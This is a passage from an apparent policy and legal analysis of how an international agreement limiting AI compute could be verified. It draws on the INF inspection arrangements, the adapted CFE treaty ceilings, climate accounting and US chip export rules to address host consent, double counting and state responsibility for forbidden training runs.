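These terms give Germany more access than Luxembourg has to Estonia's data embassy, where officials can presume consent to enter only in an emergency. A hub agreement on the German model could divide authority over one building by subject. Saudi officials could give notice and enter to check the wiring and cooling, while French law governed the computing done on the chips. The agreement would need to limit the exception for classified areas, because the guest state could otherwise classify every server hall.

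Neither agreement helped a Soviet inspector, who belonged to neither the visiting force nor the host's administration. If anything, the 1951 agreement made inspections harder, because it requires each member to seek laws that protect the other members' installations and official information on its territory.

### Two parties and seven hosts

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 8 December 1987, required them to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the United States had 429 such missiles deployed, all in other countries, with 182 in West Germany, 119 in Britain, 108 in Italy and 20 in Belgium. It also had a base in the Netherlands that was still empty. The Soviet Union kept most of its missiles at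 home but had 107 in East Germany and 39 in Czechoslovakia.

The Soviet Union had wanted a treaty with more parties, which would also have required West Germany to scrap some of its own shorter-range missiles. The United States insisted on a treaty between the two powers. One argument was that only the two powers held the nuclear warheads in peacetime, as the United States does under nuclear sharing. West Germany separately promised to destroy its missiles and did so without INF inspections.

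The hosts therefore had no duties under the treaty, but Article XI gave each power the right to inspect the other's missile sites on the hosts' territory. The two powers could not create that right without the hosts' consent. An AI agreement would have the same gap if France joined but Saudi Arabia, which hosts its hub, did not.

### The hosts' consent

The United States negotiated with the five countries hosting its missile bases while it was still negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988). The six countries signed the Basing Countries Agreement on 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty was signed. The agreement's text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991).

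The hosts agreed to inspections on their territory and promised to help the United States carry out its obligations there. They took on no other duties under the treaty. The United States "remains fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for its sites in their countries, so if Belgium had turned inspectors away, the Soviet Union could have held the United States responsible. In return, the United States promised not to accept any change to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts without their consent.

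Each host also exchanged notes with the Soviet Union. Britain's notes are published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991). On 21 December 1987, the foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, offered to grant inspection rights if the Soviet Union undertook to "strictly comply" with the treaty's inspection rules on British territory. The Soviet ambassador gave the undertaking the same day. This gave Britain a Soviet commitment that did not depend on the United States. According to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, a minister told the House of Lords that the notes and the basing agreement were both international treaties.

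Parliamentary approval could come after an agreement had entered into force. Belgium exchanged its notes in February 1988, but the bill to approve them and the basing agreement is dated 14 June, two weeks after the basing agreement entered into force (Chambre des Représentants, *Projet de loi portant approbation des Actes internationaux suivants*, 1988).

### How an inspection worked

The table shows the timetable for a short-notice Soviet inspection of an American base in Western Europe, as the basing agreement and Richter describe it.

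| Stage | Time limit | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting to a proposed inspector | 15 days after receiving the list | The host, through the United States |
| Issuing visas, valid for at least two years | 25 days after receiving the list | The host |
| Giving notice of an inspection | At least 16 hours before arrival | The Soviet Union told the United States, which told the host |
| Approving the flight | 90 minutes after receiving the flight plan | The host |
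| Naming the site | 4 to 24 hours after arrival | The inspectors |
| Stopping missiles from leaving the site | 1 hour after the inspectors named it | The United States |
| Getting the inspectors to the site | 9 hours after they named it | The host, with the United States |
| Inspecting | 24 hours, plus up to 8 if the escorts agreed | The inspectors, with escorts |

The host could reject only people who had committed a crime in its territory or in the United States, or whom either country had sentenced or expelled. The United States then had to keep them off the list of inspectors. If an inspector broke the rules later, the host could have him disqualified. But it couldn't use these rights to stop an inspection, because the other people on the list already had visas.

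Inspectors entered each host country through a single airport. Britain's was RAF Greenham Common, itself one of the missile bases. The host and the United States could jointly examine the inspectors' equipment and impound anything unrelated to the inspection. The United States chose the escorts, but the host could nominate one or more of them. The host chose the route to the site and could ask the United States for a briefing after the inspection.

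Soviet inspectors had much the same immunity as diplomats. The host country could not arrest or prosecute them unless the Soviet Union waived their immunity, and their papers and aircraft were inviolable.

This timetable would be just about fast enough for an AI hub. If inspectors arrived 16 hours after giving notice, named the site four hours later and took the full nine hours to get there, they would reach it 29 hours after giving notice. A hub with 20,000 H100s would need about 35 hours to reach the MIRI draft's training limit, so an operator that started a forbidden run on hearing of the inspection would still be running it when the inspectors got there. But if they waited the full 24 hours before naming the site, they could reach it 49 hours after giving notice.

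The delay in naming the site mattered because the base's commander could not be sure where the inspectors were going. In a country with only one hub, the first notice would reveal the site, so an AI agreement could require the operator to stop deleting records and stop copying models out of the hub as soon as the notice arrived.

### The Soviet bases, and the number of inspections

The arrangements for Soviet bases were similar. East Germany exchanged notes with the United States on 23 December 1987, and Czechoslovakia did so on 5 January 1988. Both also made agreements with the Soviet Union. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history published by the American inspection agency, reports that American inspectors entered through Leipzig and Prague. In July 1988, an American team inspected the Soviet base at Hranice in Czechoslovakia, which the missiles had left in March.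 The Soviet escort team included Czechoslovak representatives.

By the end of May 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States had carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviet Union 230, according to Richter. These totals include inspections in the two powers' own countries, and host countries had far fewer. Britain had eight inspections over five visits up to November 1990, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1990). Germany recorded 74 inspections between 1989 and 1998, at twelve sites in the former West and East Germany.

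Richter reports no major problems with the short-notice inspections. The most serious dispute he describes was inside the Soviet Union and involved no host state. American inspectors were watching the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk because it still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. In March 1989, the Soviet side refused to let them X-ray three rail cars because the two governments had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready for use. Settling the dispute took a complaint from the American secretary of state and several days of talks between experts. Inspectors at an AI hub could have similar trouble with software for reading the operator's logs, so the parties would need to approve such tools before the first visit.

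The inspections continued after East Germany and the Soviet Union ceased to exist. After German unification in October 1990, German officials escorted American teams to the former Soviet bases and Soviet teams to the American ones. When the Soviet Union broke up the following year, the former republics that became parties to the treaty agreed to continue the inspections.

The main weakness was that inspections ended on 31 May 2001. The treaty itself had no end date, but its inspections, the basing agreement and Britain's notes with Moscow all ran for thirteen years. When the United States and Russia accused each other of violations after 2014, they had no recent inspection data to help settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. A host's consent under an AI agreement should therefore last as long as the hub contains chips.

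### A chain of consents for a data centre

Inspectors at an American base in Belgium needed consent from the United States and from Belgium. A commercial hub would add a third party, the operator. The table applies this chain of consent to a French Extended Hub in Saudi Arabia inspected by an international agency. No AI proposal sets out such a chain, so the table's last column is an inference.

| Consent | American bases | French hub |
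|---|---|---|
| From the guest to the inspecting side | INF Treaty | The AI agreement |
| From the host to the guest | Basing Countries Agreement | A clause in the hub agreement |
| From the host to the inspecting side | Exchange of notes | A Saudi agreement with the agency on visas, immunities and respect for Saudi law |
| From the operator to the guest | Unnecessary, because American forces ran the bases | A condition of the operator's French licence |

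The operator's consent matters because even if both governments let inspectors into the server hall, the operator's staff could still refuse to show them the logs.

If France and Saudi Arabia had both joined the AI agreement, its text could include the first three consents. The missile precedent is more useful when the host has not joined. Belgium admitted Soviet inspectors without accepting any limit on its own weapons, and Saudi Arabia could likewise admit inspectors to a French hub without accepting a cap on its own chips. Otherwise, France would have to invite inspectors and hope that Saudi Arabia gave them visas. The precedent doesn't help when the guest has not joined, because the missiles' owners were always parties to the treaty. Inspectors would then need the guest's consent in the hub agreement.

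A host that consents in this way opens only the guest's sites to inspection. In Britain, Soviet inspectors could visit only the American facilities at Greenham Common and Molesworth, as a minister explained in Hansard (1987). If a French hub shared a building with Saudi chips, inspectors could follow a suspicious cable to the wall but not into the next room. The hub agreement could prevent this by requiring a separate building, or by extending Saudi consent to anything directly connected to the hub's chips.

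The number of agreements should be manageable. The INF Treaty needed ten further agreements to cover seven host countries: the basing agreement, five exchanges of notes with Moscow, two with Washington, and the Soviet Union's agreements with its two hosts. With a single inspection agency, Saudi Arabia would need one agreement with the agency, however many guests it had. If American and Chinese officials inspected instead, as Scher and colleagues propose, Saudi Arabia might need two. Each guest's hub agreement would also need an inspection clause, but the wording could be the same in all of them.

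The agency should notify both governments directly, as the OPCW does for chemical weapons. Under the INF arrangements, the United States told the host country about each inspection. This worked because the two were allies and the United States was responsible for any delay. A state that was hiding something at its facility abroad might be slow to notify the host.

If a hub's operator came from a third state, that state might also have to consent. For example, if an American company ran the French hub, American law might forbid it to disclose some records, so the United States would have to consent as well.

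### How far the comparison goes

The INF inspectors had only a few places to visit. The United States had twelve sites in Western Europe and the Soviet Union had seven in its two host countries, all on a list the two powers had exchanged before signing the treaty. Inspectors couldn't visit a suspected site that wasn't on the list. The MIRI draft allows such visits, so a host would have to consent to inspections at addresses that nobody could name in advance, which governments would probably find much harder to accept.

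The inspectors were also looking for large objects. They could search any on-site building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a banned item, and they had no reason to open a filing cabinet. An AI chip would fit in a briefcase, and a training run is not a physical object.

The guards at the bases took orders from the government that had signed the treaty. A company that runs a data centre has customers and trade secrets to protect, and might go to court before letting inspectors in. The closest parallel under the INF Treaty is the Hercules company's factory in Utah, where up to 30 Soviet inspectors could watch the gates around the clock. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but had no right to enter the plant. Watching a data centre's gates would likewise help inspectors count chips but reveal very little about AI training.

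The biggest difference is that the Western European hosts wanted the treaty to succeed. It removed all Soviet SS-20 missiles, which could hit targets throughout Europe. Howe wrote in his note that Britain "wholeheartedly endorse[d]" it. The hosts had to set up new offices in their ministries and keep escorts available at short notice, but the work shrank as the bases closed. East Germany and Czechoslovakia also consented, but they were Soviet allies and probably had little choice.

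The host of an AI hub would expect to keep it and earn money from it for decades, and could lose a tenant if an inspection found a forbidden training run. The host might agree to inspections only if it couldn't get the hub without them. The parties to an AI agreement could create that incentive by promising not to install chips in any country that had not already consented to inspections.

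## Compute counted twice or not at all

Inspectors compare the chips in a building with what a state has declared. If two states have declared the same chips, or neither has, the parties will get the wrong total even if inspectors can enter every site.

Suppose an agreement caps the AI chips each state may hold. The host has a cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents and holds 450,000 of its own. The guest has a cap of 1,000,000 and holds 950,000 at home. An enclave on the host's territory but under the guest's law holds another 100,000.

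| Rule | Host's count | Guest's count | Over its cap | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory decides | 550,000 | 950,000 | Host | 1,500,000 |
| Guest's jurisdiction decides | 450,000 | 1,050,000 | Guest | 1,500,000 |
| Both states count the enclave | 550,000 | 1,050,000 | Both | 1,600,000 |
| Neither state counts it | 450,000 | 950,000 | Neither | 1,400,000 |

The true total is 1.5 million, exactly the sum of the two caps. But before counting the enclave, each state has room for only 50,000 more, so a state that counts the whole enclave goes over its cap.

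Each government therefore has a reason to prefer the last row and leave the enclave for the other to count. If both did, the register would be missing 100,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40 per cent of peak speed could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about seven hours.

### A formula for any number of states

Let $x_{ij}$ be the compute on the territory of state $i$ under the jurisdiction of state $j$. If $i$ and $j$ are the same state, the chips are at home under that state's own law. If they differ, the chips are in an enclave. The true total $T$ and the amount in enclaves $E$ are

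$$T = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} x_{ij}, \qquad E = \sum_{i \neq j} x_{ij}$$

Under a territorial rule, state $i$ reports every entry whose first index is $i$. Under a jurisdictional rule, state $j$ reports every entry whose second index is $j$. Either way, each entry appears in exactly one report, so the reports add up to $T$.

If every state reports both what is on its territory and what is under its law, the entries with $i = j$ still appear once, but each enclave appears in two reports. If every state leaves enclaves out, only the entries with $i = j$ remain. The reported totals are then

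$$R_{\text{both}} = T + E, \qquad R_{\text{neither}} = T - E$$

The overcount and the undercount therefore both equal $E$, which is 100,000 in the example. Without enclaves, $E$ is zero and all four rules give the same answer.

A correct total doesn't prove that the entries are correct. If two states counted the same hub of 100,000 and no state counted another hub of that size, the errors would cancel out. The overcount can be larger than $E$ if the operator's home state reports too. A Saudi hub under French law with an American operator could appear in three reports, which would overstate the total by twice the hub's size.

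### Three small hubs in one building

A threshold can also leave compute uncounted. Suppose three foreign governments each have a hub with 15 H100-equivalents in the same building in Riyadh. The MIRI draft's register covers clusters of more than 16, so each government could count only its own 15 and report nothing, although the building holds 45.

Under Scher and colleagues' definition, the 45 chips are one covered cluster because they are in the same place. (Chips in different places also count together if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second.) But each party has to register only the clusters within its jurisdiction, and under a guest-state reading no guest has more than 15 of the chips within its jurisdiction.

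The draft also forbids parties to split up chips to evade the rules. That would apply to a government that divided its own cluster, but not to three guests who had never spoken to each other, because they would not have split anything up.

One such building would matter little. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the training limit, so 45 would need about eight and a half months. A hundred such hubs with fast connections between them would have 1,500 chips and could reach it in about eight days.

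The host can best prevent this because it knows who all the tenants are. An agreement could require the host to add up the chips in each building, regardless of whose law applies to them, and report any building over the threshold. Every guest would then have to disclose how many chips it has, at least to the agency, even if it has only a few. The electricity meter would provide a rough check, since at 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 16 chips need about 22 kilowatts and 45 need 63.

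### Customers who come and go

In a Virtual Hub, the responsible state can change with the customer. Suppose a hub has 1,000 H100-equivalents. In a 90-day reporting period, a German company rents all of them for 30 days and a South Korean company for 45, and they are idle for the last 15. If the register records only who is renting the chips on the final day, neither Germany nor South Korea will report any of them.

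Reporting averages would be fairer. Germany would report 333 chips and South Korea 500, and Saudi Arabia would have to report the idle 167 for the total to equal 1,000. But the averages would not show the most important fact, that the German company had 1,000 chips to itself for a month. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is just long enough to reach the MIRI draft's training limit.

A cap on holdings therefore works better if Saudi Arabia counts all 1,000 machines all the time. A limit on training needs a separate record that assigns each run to the customer's state.

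The difference between owning chips and using them is already large. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, although it owned very little hardware. It rented from American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, so counting by user instead of owner would probably not change the American total much.

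For China, the choice matters more:

| What counts as China's | Estimate | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | 1.12 million H100-equivalents | 5 to 6% |
| Chips that ended up in China since 2022 | Given only as a share | About 10% |
| Chips in China plus those that Chinese users reach remotely | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | About 14% |

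The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten report. The location figure, from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is based on customs records and includes chips that China makes itself. The last estimate comes from ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The share assumes a world total of 20 million.

These estimates use different methods, and smuggling explains part of the gap between them. China's share could still more than double depending on the rule, so the choice of rule would matter to negotiators.

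### Two ceilings for the same tank

European governments designed a system for counting equipment under two states at once. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. It set equal limits for the two Cold War alliances, but one of them soon dissolved. Thirty states therefore signed a revised version, OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), in Istanbul.

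The adapted treaty gave each state a national ceiling and a territorial ceiling. The national ceiling covered the state's own equipment anywhere in the treaty's area. The territorial ceiling covered ground equipment on a state's soil, including foreign equipment it had allowed in. An American tank in Germany would count towards both the American national ceiling and the German territorial one.

This isn't double counting, because each list separately adds up to the true total and nobody adds the two together. In the formula above, a territorial ceiling limits the sum of $x_{ij}$ over all $j$, and a national ceiling limits the sum over all $i$.

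The host also had to consent explicitly before foreign equipment arrived and report that equipment along with its own. All equipment in the limited categories had to be "accounted for and controlled by a State Party". A state that lost authority over some of its equipment kept its obligations. An AI agreement with the same wording would require at least one state to count the enclave.

In the example, the enclave would count towards the guest's national ceiling and put the guest 50,000 over it. The adapted treaty let a state raise its national ceiling if another state lowered its own by the same amount and the other parties had 90 days' notice. Under the same rule, the host could lower its ceiling from 500,000 to 450,000, which is all it needs for its own chips, and the guest could raise its ceiling to 1,050,000. Both would then comply, as long as the host's territorial ceiling was at least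 550,000.

In any five-year period, the treaty let a state raise its ceiling for tanks by 40 tanks or 20 per cent, whichever was greater, but never by more than 150 tanks unless every party agreed. A similar limit on AI compute would stop a rich guest state from quickly acquiring the allowances of a dozen host states.

A territorial ceiling would limit how much compute a host could gain by ending a hub agreement and taking over all the hub's chips. The ceiling would be useful even though customers can use chips from another continent, because the chips themselves stay where they are. The adapted treaty had no territorial ceiling for aircraft, presumably because they move so easily.

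The treaty also let a host exceed its territorial ceiling by up to 153 tanks for a temporary deployment, or 459 in exceptional circumstances, but the host had to update the other parties every two months. A similar allowance on a host's national compute ceiling could be useful if a hub agreement ended and 100,000 chips came under the host's law overnight. The host would have time to remove some of them without immediately breaking the international agreement.

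The adapted treaty never entered into force. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in Istanbul. Russia's State Duma urged the other parties to ratify, in a statement available from the Dutch Treaty Database. In July 2007, Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty after 150 days, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia left the original treaty in November 2023.

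The two ceilings were therefore never tested. The main dispute was over troops whose hosts wanted them to leave, so the treaty's failure is weak evidence of whether the counting would have worked.

But the Duma also identified a real gap when it complained of "grey areas" in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had not joined the treaty and where NATO might station forces. Both kinds of ceiling applied only on the parties' territory, so NATO tanks in Estonia would not have counted towards either. An AI agreement could avoid this gap by counting a party's chips anywhere in the world, including in a hub whose host country has not joined.

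### Paired adjustments, and fuel that no country counts

Under climate agreements, each country reports the greenhouse gases emitted within its borders. Article 6 of the Paris Agreement also lets a country pay for a reduction elsewhere and count it towards its own target, as Switzerland has done with electric buses in Bangkok. To prevent both countries from counting the same reduction, the rules require a "corresponding adjustment", in which the buyer subtracts the tonnes from its emissions and the seller adds them to its own.

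An AI agreement could do the same with chips. Each state would first count what is on its territory, and then the host and guest could agree to move some or all of an enclave to the guest's account:

$$A_i = H_i - \sum_j a_{ij} + \sum_j a_{ji}$$

Here $H_i$ is the compute on state $i$'s territory, $a_{ij}$ is the amount that state $i$ moves to state $j$'s account, and $A_i$ is the adjusted figure that the agreement compares with the cap. Each transfer is subtracted from one state's figure and added to another's, so the adjusted figures still add up to $T$.

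In the example, the two states could move 50,000 of the enclave's 100,000 H100-equivalents to the guest's account. The host would then have 500,000 on its account and the guest 1,000,000, which are exactly their caps.

Paired adjustments may defeat the purpose of the cap, because the guest would still control 1,050,000 H100-equivalents while its account showed 1,000,000. Trading makes sense for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm whichever country emits it. With chips, it matters which state controls them if the parties mainly want to prevent any one state from having too much computing power. Paired adjustments therefore suit an agreement that limits the world's total compute much better than one that limits each state's power.

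They also fail if only one state makes its entry. The host would be eager to subtract the chips, while the guest might put off adding them. The agency could keep the chips from going uncounted by accepting the host's subtraction only after the guest had added them. If the guest was not a party to the agreement, the chips would have to stay on the host's account.

Climate negotiators have also left emissions from international shipping and aviation, roughly 3 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, out of every country's total. In 1996, the secretariat of the UN climate convention listed eight ways to deal with these emissions, including assigning them to the country that sold the fuel, the operator's country or the destination. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face much the same choice over compute in a data zone, which they could assign to the state where it is located, the operator's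 state or the customer's.

Governments could not agree on which country should count the emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to work on the problem through the UN agencies for shipping and aviation, and the aviation agency did not adopt its offsetting scheme until 2016. Countries still report emissions from this fuel, but separately from their national totals.

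That separate line is the useful part of the precedent. If the parties to an AI agreement could not decide whose cap an enclave belonged under, they could still require someone to report its compute. The 100,000 H100-equivalents in the example would then appear under "enclaves" instead of going uncounted. Reporting without a cap would be only a stopgap, because states could move their growth into enclaves. The parties could also set a common cap for all enclaves, separate from the national ones, but they would need an agency that could allocate it among competing hubs.

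### American export rules

The United States has tried to limit chips by both location and company headquarters in one system. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that licenses chip exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 had few restrictions, while countries such as China in Tier 3 could import almost no advanced chips. Every country in Tier 2, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", would have had a cap on these imports, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

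The basic cap for a Tier 2 country was about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. But companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a separate status. An approved company's chips would not count towards the country's cap, but the company could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one Tier 2 country. An approved American company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 in Saudi Arabia, nearly three times the Saudi cap.

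This avoided double counting, because each chip counted against either the country's limit or the company's. It also meant that only BIS kept count, so no two governments had to reconcile their figures. But which limit applied depended on where the company was headquartered. An American company's hub in Saudi Arabia would have counted against the company's limit whether French, American or Saudi law applied inside it.

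*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the caps could push countries towards Chinese alternatives and hurt states such as Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, whose AI plans depended on having more compute. Limits on where compute is located also do little about remote use, because "you can dial in remotely", as the researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

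The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For a while, it was unclear which parts of the older guidance still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The article reported that Chinese firms might have bought advanced chips without licences during an 18-month gap, although officials disputed that the gap had existed.

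A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) described its purpose as preventing companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It has no caps for countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on three things:

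- **Where the chips are going.** The rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Saudi Arabia is in one of the three groups, so chips for a Saudi hub would presumably need a licence.
- **Who receives them.** In the five added countries, qualifying companies with American headquarters or an American parent don't need this licence, but the exporter has to report the transaction.
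- **Who will use them.** Anywhere in the world, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

The limit for such customers is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has 15,824 units, so this is about 758 H100-equivalents.

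Suppose an American company in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100-equivalents to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The first ground for requiring a licence might not apply, because the company is American, but the exporter would still need one because of the customer. Overlapping tests cause no trouble for licensing, since an exporter needs a licence if any of them applies, but under a cap each chip has to count towards exactly one total.

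To deal with splitting, the new rule adds up compute across "linked data centers" that share work and data as a single system. It also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, and data centres that already do so above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. An AI agreement could copy both provisions. Going by Morrison Foerster's description, however, an operator with ten unconnected sites could apparently provide 700 H100-equivalents at each without crossing the threshold. To limit the total, an agreement would have to add up compute across unconnected sites too.

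### What serial numbers would add

Serial numbers would almost completely solve double counting. If both states listed the enclave's chips, the agency could find the serial numbers that appeared twice and remove the duplicates. In the example, the host's 550,000 plus the guest's 1,050,000, minus the 100,000 on both lists, gives the correct 1.5 million. A real register would list physical chips and convert them to H100-equivalents afterwards. The parties would still have to decide whose cap the enclave counted towards.

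Chips that neither state lists are harder to find, because there are no register entries to compare. The agency would need a list from the manufacturers of every chip they had made. Any serial number on that list that was missing from the national registers would need an explanation, unless the chip had been verifiably destroyed. The MIRI draft would track new chips from the factory onwards, but for existing chips it would require serial numbers only "where available".

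Outsiders can already trace many existing chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work.

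Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its figures are estimates from sales data, company disclosures and analysts' reports, so "traced" overstates their precision. Epoch did not follow individual chips and has no list of serial numbers. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company and doesn't apply strict legal criteria when several companies share ownership.

The 20.2 million figure is probably also in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Many newer chips count as more than one H100, so the number of devices to register could be quite different from 20.2 million.

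An owner's name also does not show where a chip is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total, though it had looked only for large ones. Epoch AI notes that the ownership data did not show which countries the chips were in as of early 2026. In October, it published separate estimates by country, based on customs records, which put 72 per cent of the AI compute since 2022 in the United States.

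Separate totals by country and by owner would not be enough to find enclaves, even if they were exact. If $H_i$ is the compute on state $i$'s territory and $G_i$ the compute under its jurisdiction, the totals give only a minimum for the amount in enclaves:

$$E \geq \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |H_i - G_i|$$

In the example, the host has 100,000 more on its territory than under its jurisdiction, and the guest has 100,000 more under its jurisdiction than on its territory, so the minimum is correctly 100,000. But if France and Germany each hosted a hub of 100,000 for the other, each state's two totals would match and the minimum would be zero. The register therefore has to name both states for each site, as a two-line entry would.

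Comparing two states' records can expose a gap even without serial numbers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also disagree for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. With serial numbers, investigators could check whether particular chips had left Malaysia.

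Such a check could matter a lot. Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The gap between those figures is 13 times the size of the enclave in the example, so an agreement with a perfect rule for enclaves could still have a very inaccurate total.

A register would become more complete over time, because most of the chips that will exist in a few years have not yet been made. Epoch found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate too, and manufacturers registered every new chip from now on, today's chips would make up about a sixth of the world's compute after two years. But an agreement that capped compute would slow that growth, so unregistered older chips would remain a larger share of the total for longer.

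## Who is held accountable when the limit is broken

A complete register shows where the chips are, but not who must answer if someone uses them for a forbidden training run. A state can meet its duty to declare chips while failing its duty to prevent forbidden training, or the reverse. France could correctly report every chip in its Saudi hub and still let a company there train a forbidden model. It could also forget to report 5,000 chips still in their boxes, which would break the agreement even though nobody had trained anything.

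The parties could make the state that declares a cluster responsible for everything anyone does with it. Japan would then always know whom to blame. But this would discourage states from declaring chips, and a cap already gives each government a reason to leave an enclave for the other to count. If the parties wrote no rule of their own, they would have to rely on the general law of state responsibility.

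### What makes a state responsible

The standard statement of this law is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The 59 articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of the text as customary law. States can agree on special rules that override the articles, so an AI agreement could replace them.

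A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state if it counts as that state's own, regardless of which state's total includes the chips.

The conduct of a state's own organs, such as its ministries and army, is always attributable to the state, even if an official exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions. The guest government runs a Private Hub itself, so a French official who started a forbidden run in France's Private Hub would put France in breach, even if the official acted against orders.

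A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to a state, but it is if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied this test strictly in 1986, in a case about the contras, who were rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and armed them, but the Court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it had not had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. Licensing a data centre gives a state far less control than the United States had over the contras. A state can also become responsible afterwards if it "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own, as France might if it defended the run and gave the model to its army.

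A state that knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible for helping, provided the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had done it. If Saudi Arabia knew that the French government was training a forbidden model in a Private Hub and kept supplying electricity, the rule would probably apply. It would be hard to apply if a private company were training the model instead, because the rule covers only help to states, and the company's training run might not be any state's wrongful act.

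When several states are responsible for the same wrong, an injured state can hold each of them responsible, but it cannot recover more than its total loss. France could not escape a claim by arguing that Saudi Arabia was more to blame.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

A host can also be responsible for what others do on its territory. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 people died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible anyway, because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

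The Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the mines, because Albania's exclusive control of its territory had kept Britain from getting direct proof. The Court did not infer this knowledge just from the mines being in Albanian waters. Albania had also been watching the channel closely, and its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines so near the shore.

The reasoning in the Corfu Channel judgment could count against the guest state in an enclave. Albania controlled both the territory and the evidence, whereas Saudi Arabia would control the territory around a French hub and France would control the logs. If a court accepts inferences because one state can withhold the direct proof, it should be more willing to draw them against France. No court has applied the judgment to a data centre, so this is only an argument Saudi Arabia's lawyers could make.

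### A forbidden run in a French Extended Hub

Suppose a private French company runs an Extended Hub near Riyadh with 20,000 H100s. France and Saudi Arabia have both joined an agreement with the MIRI draft's terms and declared the hub accurately. The company starts a training run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations without telling either government. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run passes the limit of $10^{24}$ after about 35 hours and finishes after four days and nine hours. A week later, an employee reports the run to the Japanese government.

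The failure to report the run in advance breaches the agreement as soon as the run starts. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, so neither government has failed to prevent a forbidden run until the run passes the limit. If either government cut the power after 30 hours, before the run reached the limit, neither would have breached that duty.

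The table sets out the case Japan could bring against each state. It is an inference from the draft and the commission's articles.

| | France (guest) | Saudi Arabia (host) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to invoke | Not to permit forbidden runs by an entity within its jurisdiction | To prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders |
| What Japan would have to show | French law applied in the hub, and France did not supervise the company properly | The run took place on Saudi soil, and Saudi Arabia knew or should have known |
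| Useful evidence | The licence, audit reports and logs | Meter readings, customs records and any warnings |
| Likely defence | The company deceived French officials | Saudi officials could not see inside |

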